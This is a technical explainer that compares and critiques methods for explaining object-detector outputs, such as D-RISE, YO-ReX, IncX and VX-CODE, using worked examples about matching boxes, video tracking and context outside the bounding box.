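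A simplified calculation shows the effect on the map, assuming that each mask shows or hides each dog as a whole, with even odds, and that neither dog affects the other's box. When the left dog is visible, the score is 0.684. When it is hidden, the score is 0.376 if the right dog is visible and 0 if not, which averages 0.188. Showing the left dog therefore raises the average score by 0.496. Showing the right dog raises it by 0.188, from 0.342 to 0.530. The right dog gets more than a third as much credit as the left one for a detection it is assumed not to affect.

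The cosine term compares the proportions of the class probabilities but ignores their size. A box with probabilities of 0.80 for "dog" and 0.16 for "cat" and a box with 0.05 and 0.01 therefore have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. An objectness score can make up for this, but Faster R-CNN has none. If its list of probabilities leaves out the "background" class, a box with very low probabilities for every object class can still count as a nearly perfect match.

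*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the cosine with the confidence in the target's class, so a box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.05 scores only 0.04. The method divides the image into about 100 regions and ranks them by adding one at a time, each time choosing the region that most increases the sum of two numbers: the best score when only the chosen regions are visible (a sufficiency test), and 1 minus the best score when only those regions are hidden (a necessity test).

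*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Visual Precision Search had an insertion score of 0.55 on the MS COCO photographs, against 0.44 for D-RISE (higher is better). Visual Precision Search needed 10,100 runs of the detector per explanation. PhaseWin uses the same scoring rule but skips unpromising regions, and it scored 0.51 with about 2,850 runs. Neither method solves the problem of the neighbouring dog, because both still take the maximum over all boxes.

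### How well have researchers tested D-RISE?

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones and found that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible. Some older saliency methods fail this test because they mostly trace the edges in a picture, so their maps look similar whatever the network has learned. The result shows that D-RISE's maps depend on the trained detector, but a map that highlighted the wrong dog would also pass the test.

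A test with planted markers is more informative because the experimenter knows one of the causes in advance. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in MS COCO and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. Its accuracy for these two classes fell by 11 to 13% on unaltered images, so it had learned to use the dots. When they moved a dot to an empty part of a scene, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. Moving the dot inside the hydrant's outline made the predicted box narrower, so the dot affected the location as well as the label.

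Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, ran a similar test with a less favourable result. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, on images with a square marker just outside the upper right corner of each annotated object. Its accuracy (mean average precision) was 83 on test images with markers and 35 on images without, so it relied heavily on the marker but also used the object. In their examples, D-RISE highlighted only the marker. Their own method, VX-CODE, reveals patches of the image in whatever order raises D-RISE's similarity score fastest, and it highlighted both the marker and the object. For aeroplanes, VX-CODE had the better insertion score (0.89 against 0.68), but D-RISE had the better deletion score (0.014 against 0.034) because removing the marker alone ruined the detection. A map can therefore score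 very well on deletion by highlighting one part the detector needs, even if it misses another.

These insertion and deletion scores are also limited because both Petsiuk and colleagues and Yamauchi and colleagues compute them with D-RISE's own similarity. If showing the dog on the right raises the similarity to the left dog's box, the same error improves the score of a map that wrongly credits the dog on the right. The problem is widespread. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that D-CLOSE and D-MFPP compare boxes in much the same way as D-RISE. Yamauchi and colleagues add BSED and FSOD to these methods. They kept the score for a fair comparison but call the design of a suitable one an open problem.

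### Explaining an object the detector missed

D-RISE can also be applied to a box that the detector did not produce. An experimenter can draw a box around a missed object and build its vector by hand, with an objectness of 1 and a probability of 1 for the correct class. The rest of the procedure stays the same. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector misses a backpack, but the map highlights its straps. They suggest that the network detected useful features but discarded the object later, perhaps during non-maximum suppression. A map with no relevant region would suggest that the network had never learned the features.

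When the detector misses an object, the map shows which pixels bring some candidate closer to the box that should have been there. It cannot show the cause of a detection that did not happen. To find out whether suppression caused the miss, one would have to look for a good candidate in the list before suppression, or run the detector with that step switched off.

Chen and colleagues come closer to explaining the failure. They search for a limited set of regions that, shown alone, makes the detector find the object with an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above its usual threshold. When such a set exists, hiding the rest of the image turns a miss into a detection, so something in the hidden part was preventing the detection. On missed objects, their method improved on earlier methods' insertion scores by 37% on MS COCO and 64% on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes.

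Comparing two targets can also help explain why a detector found an object but gave it the wrong label or box. Petsiuk and colleagues compute one map for the detector's answer and another for the correct answer, then subtract one from the other. For a television labelled "microwave", the difference highlighted the surrounding objects. For an umbrella whose box was too large, it highlighted the handle. The television's two targets differ in label and the umbrella's differ in box, so the subtraction separates the causes of the label from the causes of the location.

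### Looser and stricter rules

The simplest alternative to D-RISE's score is to check whether any box still has the target's label. YO-ReX, a version of ReX for detectors, does this in its search. The check works well when the objects in an image belong to different classes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a test on a classifier that gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The smallest sufficient regions were clearly different, the white scoop for "ice cream" and the brown drizzle for "chocolate sauce". But the label alone cannot distinguish two objects of the same class, such as two dogs.

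BODEM, one of the tools in Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad's survey, compares only how much the boxes overlap. It can be used with detectors that don't reveal class scores, but if a box stayed in place while its label changed from "dog" to "cat", BODEM would still treat it as the same detection.

Other rules require both the same label and a minimum overlap. SODEx, also in the survey, scores a changed image by the detector's confidence in a box of the same class in a similar place, or 0 if there is no such box. It then uses LIME to estimate how much each region of the image contributes to that score. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of detectors for conservation monitoring, edits regions that touch the target's box until the target's confidence drops below 0.5. It counts the target as absent if no box overlaps the original by more than 0.2. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) requires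 an IoU above 0.9 when it checks the detector's final output.

The table applies five rules to three possible results of masking the left dog's surroundings or the dog itself. In the last column there is no second dog, and the relabelled box has an objectness of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the original.

| Matching rule | What the explanation is about | Box shifts (IoU 0.8) | Box vanishes, other dog's box remains (IoU 0.4) | Label becomes "cat" (IoU 0.95) |
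|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label anywhere | Why the detector reports any dog | kept | kept | lost |
| Overlap only (BODEM) | Why there is a box here | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Same label, IoU above 0.2 (*On Thin Ice*) | Why there is a dog roughly here | kept | kept | lost |
| Same label, IoU above 0.9 (Padmanabhan and colleagues) | Why there is a dog in exactly this place | lost | lost | lost |
| Highest similarity (D-RISE) | Why there is a detection like this one | 0.684 | 0.376 | 0.171 |

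With the threshold of 0.2, the right dog is counted as the left one, and with the threshold of 0.9, the left dog is counted as missing when its box has only moved a little. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 would get both cases right in this example, but no fixed threshold will be correct for every image. The boxes around two people in a crowd can overlap by more than 0.4, and the box around a half-masked dog can shrink to less than half its size.

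### Following one candidate through the network

An experimenter who can read the network's internal values doesn't need to compare final boxes. SSD and EfficientDet start from a fixed set of default boxes and compute a class score and a corrected position for each. The default boxes are the same in every run, whatever the image contains. In their "single-box setting", Padmanabhan and colleagues record which default box produced the detection and measure its score and position again after each change to the image, even if it no longer appears in the output. This also lets them explain partly trained detectors that do not yet report the object. A default box can also give gradient methods an output to start from when a detector misses an object, although Petsiuk and colleagues had held that these methods cannot explain missed objects because they have no such output.

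*ODAM* (2023) uses gradients to draw a separate heat map for any single number in a prediction, such as the class score or the position of one side of the box. Its version of non-maximum suppression also compares the heat maps of two boxes to help decide whether they are duplicates.

If a method follows only one candidate, another may take over its object. Suppose candidates A and B both surround the left dog, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.85, and non-maximum suppression removes B. Masking the dog's ear lowers A to 0.30 and leaves B unchanged, so the detector now reports B in almost the same place. The ear was necessary for A's high score but not for detecting the dog. This is the preemption that non-maximum suppression creates, and a method that tracks only A will overstate the ear's importance. Such a method explains why a particular candidate scored highly, which is more useful to someone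 debugging the network than to someone who sees only the final boxes.

DETR and its successors need no suppression. As *MDETR* (2021) describes the design, the network has a fixed number of object queries, learned vectors that act as slots, and turns each query into either one box and a label or the answer "no object". A query is not tied to a particular object, so following the same query from the original image to the masked one does not guarantee that its box is for the same object. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) looked at all predictions with a confidence above 0.8 on the MS COCO validation images and found that a single query, number 71 in one version of DETR, made about 7.5% of them. This query detected many different classes and tended to detect medium and large objects near the centre of the image.

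The queries also influence one another. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes them as competing for objects through the layers that connect them. If masking makes the left dog look smaller or further from the centre, a different query may well detect it. Query 71 would then output "no object" even though the detector still found the dog, just as candidate A loses its score while candidate B still detects the dog.

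### Why this place, apart from why this label

A detection combines a class label with four numbers for the sides of the box, and each of the five may have different causes. In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell (2023) compute five maps for each detection, one for each side and one for the class. Gradient maps are noisy, so they average the maps from 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added. Each copy yields a new list of boxes, so even this method needs a matching rule, and they pair boxes whose IoU exceeds 0.7.

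To check the maps, they divided each object's outline into thirds and measured how much of the left-side map fell in the left third and how much in the middle, then did the same for the other sides. They report substantial overlap with the expected thirds for both detectors they tested, although some objects had low values. The test assumes that the pixels that determine the left side of a box are at the left of the object. This is plausible, but a detector might infer where a dog ends from its head and posture, and a correct map would then score badly.

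*DExT* draws the same five maps and tests them by deleting pixels and tracking the box's overlap, its movement and the class probability. For EfficientDet, deleting pixels in the order given by any of the four side maps had a similar effect on the box as a whole, so the test does not show that the left-side map is specific to the left side. In the paper's examples, EfficientDet's maps sometimes lined up visibly with the sides they were meant to explain, while those for Faster R-CNN showed a checkerboard pattern.

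Yamauchi and colleagues separate location from label without gradients, by changing the weights in D-RISE's score:

IoU^(1−α) × cosine^α.

The score depends almost entirely on the box when α is near 0, and almost entirely on the class when α is near 1. For a surfboard, α = 0.01 selected areas near the front and rear ends, and α = 0.99 selected the rear end and the sea around it. For one apple among several, α = 0.01 selected patches along the outline of its box, while α = 0.99 also selected the other apples.

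The example of the two dogs shows why the other apples appear. With α = 0.99, the left dog's shifted box has an IoU of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.95, so it scores 0.95. The right dog's box has an IoU of 0.4 and a cosine of 0.99, so it scores 0.98 and is chosen as the match, even though the detector still finds the left dog. When the score gives almost no weight to location, the method explains the presence of the label anywhere in the image. Explaining why the left dog in particular is called "dog" requires holding the location fixed and comparing the class probabilities there.

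Explaining location alone has the opposite problem, since a detector with thousands of candidate boxes nearly always has one that overlaps the target. Gu and colleagues report deletion results for Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. As pixels were deleted, starting with those D-RISE ranked most important, the class score averaged 0.09 over the whole deletion, while the IoU of the closest box averaged 0.36. Some of that overlap may come from boxes unrelated to the object, so it doesn't show that the detector could still locate the object.

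*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) uses a rule that reduces this problem. For each object in a photograph, the researchers select the predicted box of the correct class with the highest IoU. They record its confidence and IoU separately, and set both to 0 if the detector predicts no box of that class. This distinguishes changes that move a box from changes that make the detector less certain, and boxes of other classes no longer count. The rule can still select a box that belongs to a second object of the same class.

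## How are many objects explained at once, and in video?

Under any matching rule, each masked image requires one run of the detector, and a photograph of a street may contain twenty detections. The obvious way to use ReX on such a photograph is to explain each detection separately, masking everything outside its box and searching inside the box for a small set of pixels that keeps the label. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, used this method as their baseline. With the detector YOLO, it needed an average of 3,864 queries for an image with 20 objects. Their own tool, YO-ReX (ANON-ReX in the preprint), needed 321 because it searches all the boxes together.

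### One masked image for every object

YO-ReX takes the following steps:

1. It runs the detector on the whole image and records every box and label.
2. It splits each box at random into four parts, numbered the same way in every box.
3. It builds a masked image that shows part 0 of every box and nothing else, another that shows part 1 of every box, and so on, and runs the detector on them.
4. For each box, it records the first part that brings back the label. If some boxes have no such part, it tries pairs of parts and then larger combinations.
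5. It masks the rest of each box for good, splits the surviving parts again and returns to step 3.
6. When it can reduce the boxes no further, it adds the results to a responsibility map that all the objects share, and starts again from new random splits.

Suppose a photograph contains a dog, a bicycle and a car. The first masked image shows the upper left quarter of each object's box, and the detector reports a dog because that quarter contains the dog's head. It reports the car in the second image and the bicycle in the third, so three runs complete the first level of the search for all three objects. ReX tests all 14 combinations of four parts, so three separate searches would have used 42 runs at this level.

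Kelly and colleagues counted the queries for three detectors on pictures from ImageNet:

| Detector | Objects in the image | ReX, one box at a time | YO-ReX | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 10 | 2,071 | 271 | 7.6 times |
| YOLO | 20 | 3,864 | 321 | 12.0 times |
| SSD | 10 | 2,069 | 483 | 4.3 times |
| SSD | 13 | 2,338 | 522 | 4.5 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 | 530 | 170 | 3.1 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 20 | 4,358 | 751 | 5.8 times |

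They claim a tenfold reduction in computation for ten objects, but only YOLO achieves it, and only with 20 objects. They also describe the amount of computation as largely independent of the number of objects. That fits the results for YOLO and SSD, but with Faster R-CNN the computation more than quadrupled between 10 and 20 objects. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so the averages for crowded images may be based on few examples.

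Kelly and colleagues also write that no published research explained the outputs of object detectors, and they call YO-ReX the first tool to do so without access to a detector's internals. But D-RISE did this in 2020, and it also uses the same masked images for every detection. D-RISE typically needs 5,000 masked images, so YO-ReX still takes much less computation. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say how much explanation quality YO-ReX loses as a result.

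### What the shared search gives up

YO-ReX keeps the first sufficient combination it finds, so its explanation depends on the order of the tests and may not be minimal. In one example, the explanation for a person is the person's foot, although the whole body is visible. Its explanations were on average 21% larger than ReX's for YOLO, 22% for SSD and 53% for Faster R-CNN. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to both the pruning and the detectors, which recognise small fragments less readily than classifiers do. The second reason seems weak if both tools explained the same detectors, as they did for the query counts.

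Testing all the objects together creates another difficulty. If a masked image shows half a bicycle and half its rider, the detector may report "bicycle" only because the rider is partly visible. To correct for this, the last stage of YO-ReX takes one box at a time and extracts an explanation as ReX does, but restores only pixels inside that box. The final set of pixels has therefore passed the test without any pixels from outside the box.

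Overlapping boxes need separate treatment. Suppose a dog lies on a sofa and its box falls inside the sofa's. The dog's pixels have high responsibility in the shared map because restoring them brings back the label "dog". An explanation of the sofa that restored pixels in order of responsibility would therefore start with the dog. YO-ReX avoids this by treating the boxes as separate layers of the map. But a detector may use the dog as evidence for the sofa, and a sofa layer that excluded the shared pixels would hide this.

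The last stage compares labels but not positions. This is less of a problem than it would be for D-RISE, because a second dog elsewhere in the photograph is masked and cannot be mistaken for the first. Still, the detector may use the pixels to draw a box around only the dog's head. The result then explains why the detector reports a dog there, but not the size of its box.

YO-ReX also excludes every pixel outside the box by design. Kelly and colleagues assume that the box contains all the information the detector needs, so they infer that the last stage must succeed by the time the whole box is visible. A detector that relies on the surroundings could fail even then. On the same assumption, they left a rival tool, EigenCam-YOLO, out of their comparison because about 30% of the pixels it highlighted lay outside the boxes, although highlighting those pixels would be correct if the detector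 used them.

Within these limits, the explanations can expose mistakes. YOLO labelled a fish as a "person" with a confidence of 0.27, and YO-ReX traced the label to the upper part of the fish, which looks rather like red hair.

### Moving a map from frame to frame

Video multiplies the computation again, because a car's camera may supply ten or more frames a second. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) avoids most of this work by computing a saliency map once and then moving it with the object. Its tool, IncX, uses D-RISE to compute the maps for the first frame. In each later frame, IncX runs the detector, and a tracking program called SORT pairs the new boxes with the old ones. SORT predicts where each old box has moved, measures how much the predictions overlap the new boxes, and picks the best overall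 pairing. IncX then shifts and stretches each object's map by the same amount as its box.

Suppose a box of 40 by 20 pixels centred at (100, 80) becomes a box of 60 by 30 pixels centred at (130, 90). A pixel with a high score at (110, 85) is 10 pixels to the right of the old centre and 5 below it. The width and height have both grown by a factor of 1.5, so the score moves to a point 15 pixels to the right of the new centre and 7.5 below it, at (145, 97.5). Interpolation fills the gaps that stretching leaves.

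Calderón-Peña and colleagues prove that this gives the correct new map under two assumptions. The first is that the map's centre of mass lies at a certain offset from the centre of the box and moves with the box. The second is that the object only moves and changes size between frames, without turning, changing shape, leaving the picture or passing behind something.

The second assumption is only approximately true of a solid object, even one that moves in a straight line. Suppose the front of a car is 10 metres from the camera and its rear is 14 metres away. After the car comes 5 metres closer, the image of the front has doubled in size while that of the rear has grown by a factor of 14/9, or about 1.56, so no single stretch fits both. The error between neighbouring frames is tiny, but it can build up because IncX derives each map from the previous one.

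A larger gap is that the geometry describes only the car. For the moved map to be correct, the detector must also keep using the same parts of the car. Calderón-Peña and colleagues acknowledge that they assume consecutive frames have similar maps, and they defend this by appealing to the laws of physics, since objects tend not to vanish or appear from nowhere. But a shadow across the headlights could make the network rely on the wheels instead, even if the car itself hasn't changed.

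### How fast and how accurate is IncX?

The researchers tested the method on three detectors (YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR), using video from four driving datasets. They also ran D-RISE on every frame for comparison. The table gives the range over the three detectors. The last column is the overlap between the two methods' sufficient pixel sets, calculated like IoU.

| Dataset | D-RISE, seconds | IncX, seconds | Speed-up | Overlap of explanations |
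|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 45–171 | 1.1–2.5 | 37–161 times | 0.33–0.67 |
| KITTI | 40–129 | 2.2–4.2 | 16–60 times | 0.43–0.69 |
| NuScenes | 95–226 | 14–39 | 6–9 times | 0.54–0.71 |
| VIPER | 114–277 | 10–28 | 9–12 times | 0.42–0.61 |

Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe IncX as two orders of magnitude faster than D-RISE in most cases, but it is more than 100 times faster in only one of the twelve combinations. They do not state whether the times are for a frame or a whole video. D-RISE ran the detector 1,000 times per frame, so a video of 100 frames would take 100,000 runs, which Faster R-CNN could hardly complete in two or three minutes. The D-RISE times are therefore probably for single frames. If the IncX times are also for single frames, even the fastest, at about a second, is too slow for KITTI's ten frames a second.

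The insertion scores of IncX and D-RISE differ by no more than 5%. Their deletion scores are also mostly close, except for RT-DETR on NuScenes, where IncX scored 0.118 and D-RISE 0.030 (lower is better). Their maps correlate strongly, at 0.82 to 0.96. Their sufficient sets match much less closely, and the overlap is lowest, at 0.33, for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the combination with the greatest speed-up. Some of this difference may come from D-RISE's random masks, since two runs of D-RISE on the same frame would also differ.

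D-RISE used a 4 by 4 grid here instead of the usual 16 by 16, so its maps had little detail that could end up wrong when they were moved. With maps this coarse, it is hard to tell from the scores whether a map shows the parts the detector uses or is just a smooth blob in the middle of the box.

### Does a sufficient set stay sufficient?

IncX extracts a sufficient explanation for each frame by choosing a threshold on the map, showing only the pixels that score above it and checking whether the detector still finds the object. It finds the threshold by binary search, testing the middle level first and then halving the remaining range after each result. With 64 levels, this takes about 6 detector runs instead of up to 64. In later frames, the search starts near the previous frame's threshold and uses fewer levels.

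Binary search finds the smallest sufficient set on the map only if sufficiency is monotonic, which means that once the visible pixels are enough, revealing more never undoes the detection. Calderón-Peña and colleagues state that it is monotonic, but work on classifiers by two of them, Chockler and Kelly, suggests otherwise. Chockler and colleagues found an average insertion score of 1.22 for ReX with ResNet50 on Pascal VOC. A score above 1 means that the network was more confident about part of an image than about all of it. They explain that an accurate ranking puts the pixels that lower confidence last.

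A classifier can keep its label when its confidence falls, as long as that label still scores higher than the others. A detector is more likely to lose an object, because a filter deletes every box that scores below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a partly visible car scores 0.60. If revealing more of the picture lowers the score to 0.45, the filter deletes the box, so the larger set of pixels is not sufficient even though it contains a sufficient set. Labels can also disappear and return, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example.

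Object detectors can succeed on part of an image after failing on the whole. Chen and colleagues hid parts of MS COCO photographs and recovered 41% of the objects that Grounding DINO had missed and 70% of those it had misclassified. Kelly and colleagues found that YOLO overlooked several yellow bottles on a crowded shelf but detected them, with low confidence, in a cropped version of the picture.

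These objects differ from the ones IncX explains, which the detector has already found in the whole frame but may lose and find again as more of the frame is revealed. Suppose the map has eight levels, and the detector finds the car when the top two are visible, loses it with three to five and finds it again from six upwards. Binary search tests four levels (failure), six (success) and five (failure), and settles on six without ever testing two, which would have been enough. The false assumption makes the explanation larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient, because the detector found the car with those six levels visible.

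IncX moves the map without intervening on the new frame, so the map is a forecast of what D-RISE would find there. The extracted set is a causal finding, because this check shows that the detector still finds the object in the new frame with everything outside the set masked. Passing the check does not confirm the map, since even a random ranking would eventually produce a sufficient set, though probably a large one.

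The size of the sets is better evidence of the map's quality. IncX's explanations were smaller than those from fresh D-RISE maps in five of the twelve combinations, and most of the others were only moderately larger, so the moved map seems good enough to guide the search. It is less useful for showing when a detector has begun to rely on something new, because IncX will keep returning the old region as long as that region is sufficient. A sudden jump in the size of the explanation would be the most likely sign of such a change.

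### Pixels that matter only together

D-RISE, and therefore IncX, gives each pixel a score for its average effect. Such a score can understate a pixel that has little effect alone but a large one in company. Yamauchi and colleagues designed VX-CODE to take account of this, using the idea of an interaction from game theory. Let f(S) be D-RISE's similarity score when only the patches in S are visible, and assume for simplicity that a blank image scores 0. The interaction between patches i and j is then

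f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}).

Suppose a patch of a surfboard scores 0.50 alone, a patch of sea scores 0.05, and the two together score 0.80. Their interaction is 0.25, so the sea matters mainly in combination with the board. If each of two car wheels scores 0.60 alone and the pair scores 0.65, the interaction is −0.55, because either wheel alone scores nearly as high as both together. A negative interaction means the parts are redundant, like the words "dull" and "tedious" in the review.

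Computing every interaction would take too long, so VX-CODE builds up the image greedily. At each step it adds the r patches that, together with those already visible, give the highest score. Even with r = 1, this captures some interactions between new patches and earlier ones. But if neither the rim nor the handle of a mug affects the score alone, a search that adds one patch at a time has no basis for choosing either first. In Yamauchi and colleagues' mug example, the search missed both at first with r = 1 and found them earlier with r = 2, which tests patches in pairs.

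Testing pairs of patches took 768 seconds per detection. Two shortcuts reduced this to 96 seconds. VX-CODE pairs only the 30 patches with the best individual scores, and it stops using pairs once it has placed a tenth of the patches. The first shortcut works against the purpose of the method, since it may exclude patches that have no effect on their own. In a test on 50 detections, though, the insertion score did not fall (0.917 without the shortcuts and 0.921 with them).

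Larger groups improve the explanations of ordinary detections only slightly. For DETR on MS COCO, the insertion score rose from 0.904 with r = 1 to 0.909 with r = 3. It rose more for mislabelled objects, from 0.707 to 0.738, perhaps because such errors more often depend on a combination of object and background. In one case, DETR labelled a dog "bird", and VX-CODE identified the sky as part of the reason.

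D-RISE scored only 0.839 for insertion on the ordinary detections, but the comparison favours VX-CODE. VX-CODE chooses patches using the same similarity score that is used to evaluate the result, and it computes separate rankings for the insertion and deletion tests, while D-RISE has to use one map for both. The two rankings can differ considerably. For a surfboard, the insertion ranking included the sea, while the deletion ranking included only the board. The insertion ranking roughly reflects which patches are sufficient for the detection, since adding them helps to rebuild it from nothing, and the deletion ranking roughly reflects which are necessary, since removing them destroys it fastest.

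### Detectors that take a text prompt

Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO and Florence-2 take a text along with the image, for example "the dog on the left", and return the matching box. Gradient-based methods do poorly on Grounding DINO. On MS COCO, ODAM had an insertion score of 0.31, compared with 0.44 for D-RISE. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network mixing image and text, so that its gradients reflect both.

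Chen and colleagues' own method, Visual Precision Search, also judges regions in combination. With 100 regions, it tests 100 candidates for first place in the ranking, 99 for second and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each candidate needs one run with the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden, so the full ranking takes 10,100 runs. Halving the number of regions cuts the number of runs to about a quarter.

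PhaseWin, the faster version from Gu and colleagues, starts each round by testing every remaining region once and adding the best one, called the anchor. It then puts regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the anchor's into a pool for closer testing, drops those with very small gains, and leaves the rest for the next round. If the gains fall sharply within a round, PhaseWin may end the round early and choose a new anchor.

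Discarding a region because it adds little now is safe only if it would not add more later. A score is called submodular if the gain from adding a region never grows as other regions become visible. If the score also never falls when a region is added, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of a given size. Chen and colleagues prove that their score has both properties, but only by assuming that each added region contributes to the detection. They also recover missed objects by hiding parts of the image, which shows that some regions hinder detection. Gu and colleagues concede that the score does not strictly meet the conditions.

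How badly it fails them seems to depend on the detector. With 50 regions, PhaseWin reduced the number of Grounding DINO runs from 2,549 to 537, while the insertion score fell from 0.52 to 0.48. For Florence-2, the number of runs fell only from 2,548 to 2,184. Gu and colleagues explain that Grounding DINO's regions are mostly redundant, so their gains shrink, while Florence-2's mostly cooperate, so a region may seem useless until others join it. They illustrate this with curves for a single picture. The scoring may also contribute, because Florence-2 reports no confidence, so the search relies on box overlap alone.

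Yamauchi and colleagues compared VX-CODE with Visual Precision Search on 100 of Grounding DINO's detections. VX-CODE had a slightly better insertion score (0.962 against 0.946) and a clearly better deletion score (0.211 against 0.300), again with a separate ranking for each test. They used r = 1 and consider the two methods' ways of adding regions essentially similar. Both methods keep the prompt fixed and change only the image, so their rankings apply to one wording of the prompt.

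A follow-up paper, *PhaseWin* (2026), extends the search to image classifiers and models that write captions. The search needs only a score for how well the visible regions recover the original output. This score is harder to define for a caption because different words may depend on different parts of the picture.

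## Do the causes of a detection lie inside its box?

YO-ReX searches for the causes of a detection only inside the detected box, while D-RISE searches the whole image. Kelly and colleagues, who built YO-ReX, call it uncontroversial that a good explanation should stay inside the box, which they assume contains everything the detector needs. They also find explanations that extend beyond the box hard to read. For a shelf of bottles, a rival tool's heat map was red almost everywhere and gave no information about any particular bottle.

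The opposing view is that a detector may use an object's surroundings, and an explanation should show when it does. Petsiuk and colleagues found examples with D-RISE. The map for a pair of skis highlighted the ski poles, and the map for a sink highlighted the tap, which was outside the box. When they averaged the maps for all the sinks in their data, the area above the box stood out again. They realised only then that the labels did not treat the tap as part of the sink. The detector had learned to use the tap anyway, since a tap usually has a sink below it.

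The contents of a detection's box can be enough to produce the detection even when something outside the box also contributes. In a photograph of a sink, the basin may be enough for the label "sink" when everything outside the box is masked, while the tap outside the box also contributes when it is visible. A search confined to the box can show that the object alone is enough, but not whether the detector also used anything outside the box.

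### How often do the causes extend outside the box?

In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) measured where the causes of detections lie. Kelly and Chockler had co-written the earlier paper that kept explanations inside the box, but here they take the opposing view. The researchers used ReX to find one minimal sufficient pixel set for each detection made by YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR in photographs from MS COCO. They used only photographs with exactly one detection.

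The share of sets not fully inside the box was 62.45% for YOLO and 63.29% for RT-DETR. The paper reports 74.58% for Faster R-CNN, but its percentages for that detector add up to about 106%, so the true figure is probably nearer 70%.

To measure the overlap between a pixel set S and a box B, the researchers used two formulas:

fraction inside = |S ∩ B| / |S|

Dice coefficient = 2|S ∩ B| / (|S| + |B|)

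Here |S ∩ B| is the number of pixels that the set and the box share. If a set has 500 pixels and 430 of them lie inside a box of 10,000 pixels, the fraction inside is 0.86 and the Dice coefficient is 860/10,500, or about 0.08.

A set counts as "not fully inside" if even one of its pixels is outside, so the headline figure overstates how scattered the causes are. When the paper's results are averaged over all confidence levels, about 86% of a set's pixels were inside the box for YOLO and 81% for RT-DETR. Fewer than 1% of YOLO's sets and about 7% of RT-DETR's were completely outside.

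The fraction inside the box tends to rise with the detector's confidence, but only weakly. The rank correlation was about 0.3 for YOLO and RT-DETR and 0.11 for Faster R-CNN, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. For YOLO, the average fraction inside was 0.53 for the least confident detections and 0.94 for the most confident.

The Dice coefficient falls slightly as confidence rises, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.18. Navaratnarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors rely on context even when they are confident. But when a set of pixels is much smaller than the box, the coefficient is low wherever the pixels are. Even if all 500 pixels in the example were inside the box, it would be only 0.10. The negative correlation may simply mean that confident detections need fewer pixels.

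Pixels outside the box are also not always context. The predicted box may cut off part of the object, or the detector may need a strip of background to see where the object ends. Some pixels may be unnecessary, since ReX's sets are only approximately minimal. The researchers also found only one set per detection, and another sufficient set may lie entirely inside the box. The 62% is therefore not the share of detections that need something outside the box.

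To see whether the outside pixels matter when the rest of the photograph is visible, the researchers altered the part of the set either inside or outside the box. They blurred the pixels, added noise, shifted them slightly or changed their values. For YOLO, changes inside the box removed the detection 7.8% of the time, and changes outside it 3.3%. For RT-DETR, the rates were 0.10% and 0.07%. The successful changes outside the box were smaller, covering about 948 pixels on average for YOLO, compared with 3,001 inside.

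In one photograph, the box around a cake filled most of the image, yet blurring a few pixels outside the box made the detection disappear. The detector's confidence in the cake was only 0.27, so a small drop was probably enough to take it below the threshold.

Pixels outside the box can thus be necessary for a detection, but they rarely are. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that this may be because many detections, like many classifications, have several sufficient sets. Using photographs with a single detection also excludes other objects that the detector recognises, which are a likely source of context.

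### A frisbee that depended on a dog

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studies objects that often appear together. Its method traces a detection's score backwards through the network to find which internal features contributed to it, then measures how much of each feature's contribution came from outside the box. The method showed that YOLOv6 used features of dogs when it detected frisbees.

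To test whether the dog in a photograph affected detection of the frisbee, researchers removed the dog with inpainting, which fills a region with plausible new content. YOLOv6 then missed the frisbee. They also switched off the dog features inside the network. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in photographs without one.

In the same test on people and surfboards, switching off the features for people affected surfboard detections more than switching off the surfboard features affected detections of people. Dreyer and colleagues had expected this, because 97% of the surfboards in the training data appear with a person, while only 5% of the people appear with a surfboard.

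The dog in the frisbee photograph met the but-for test for a cause of the detection, at least with that inpainted background. An explanation confined to the frisbee's box could not have included the dog.

### The pointing game

The pointing game, a common test of saliency maps, measures how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box or outline that a person drew around the object. A map that correctly highlighted a dog outside that area could therefore score worse. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE scored 0.97 on YOLOv3's detections, compared with 0.73 for a simple gradient map and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. With outlines instead of boxes, D-RISE scored 0.85. Gu and colleagues also use a variant called the energy pointing game, which measures how strongly the whole map is concentrated around the object.

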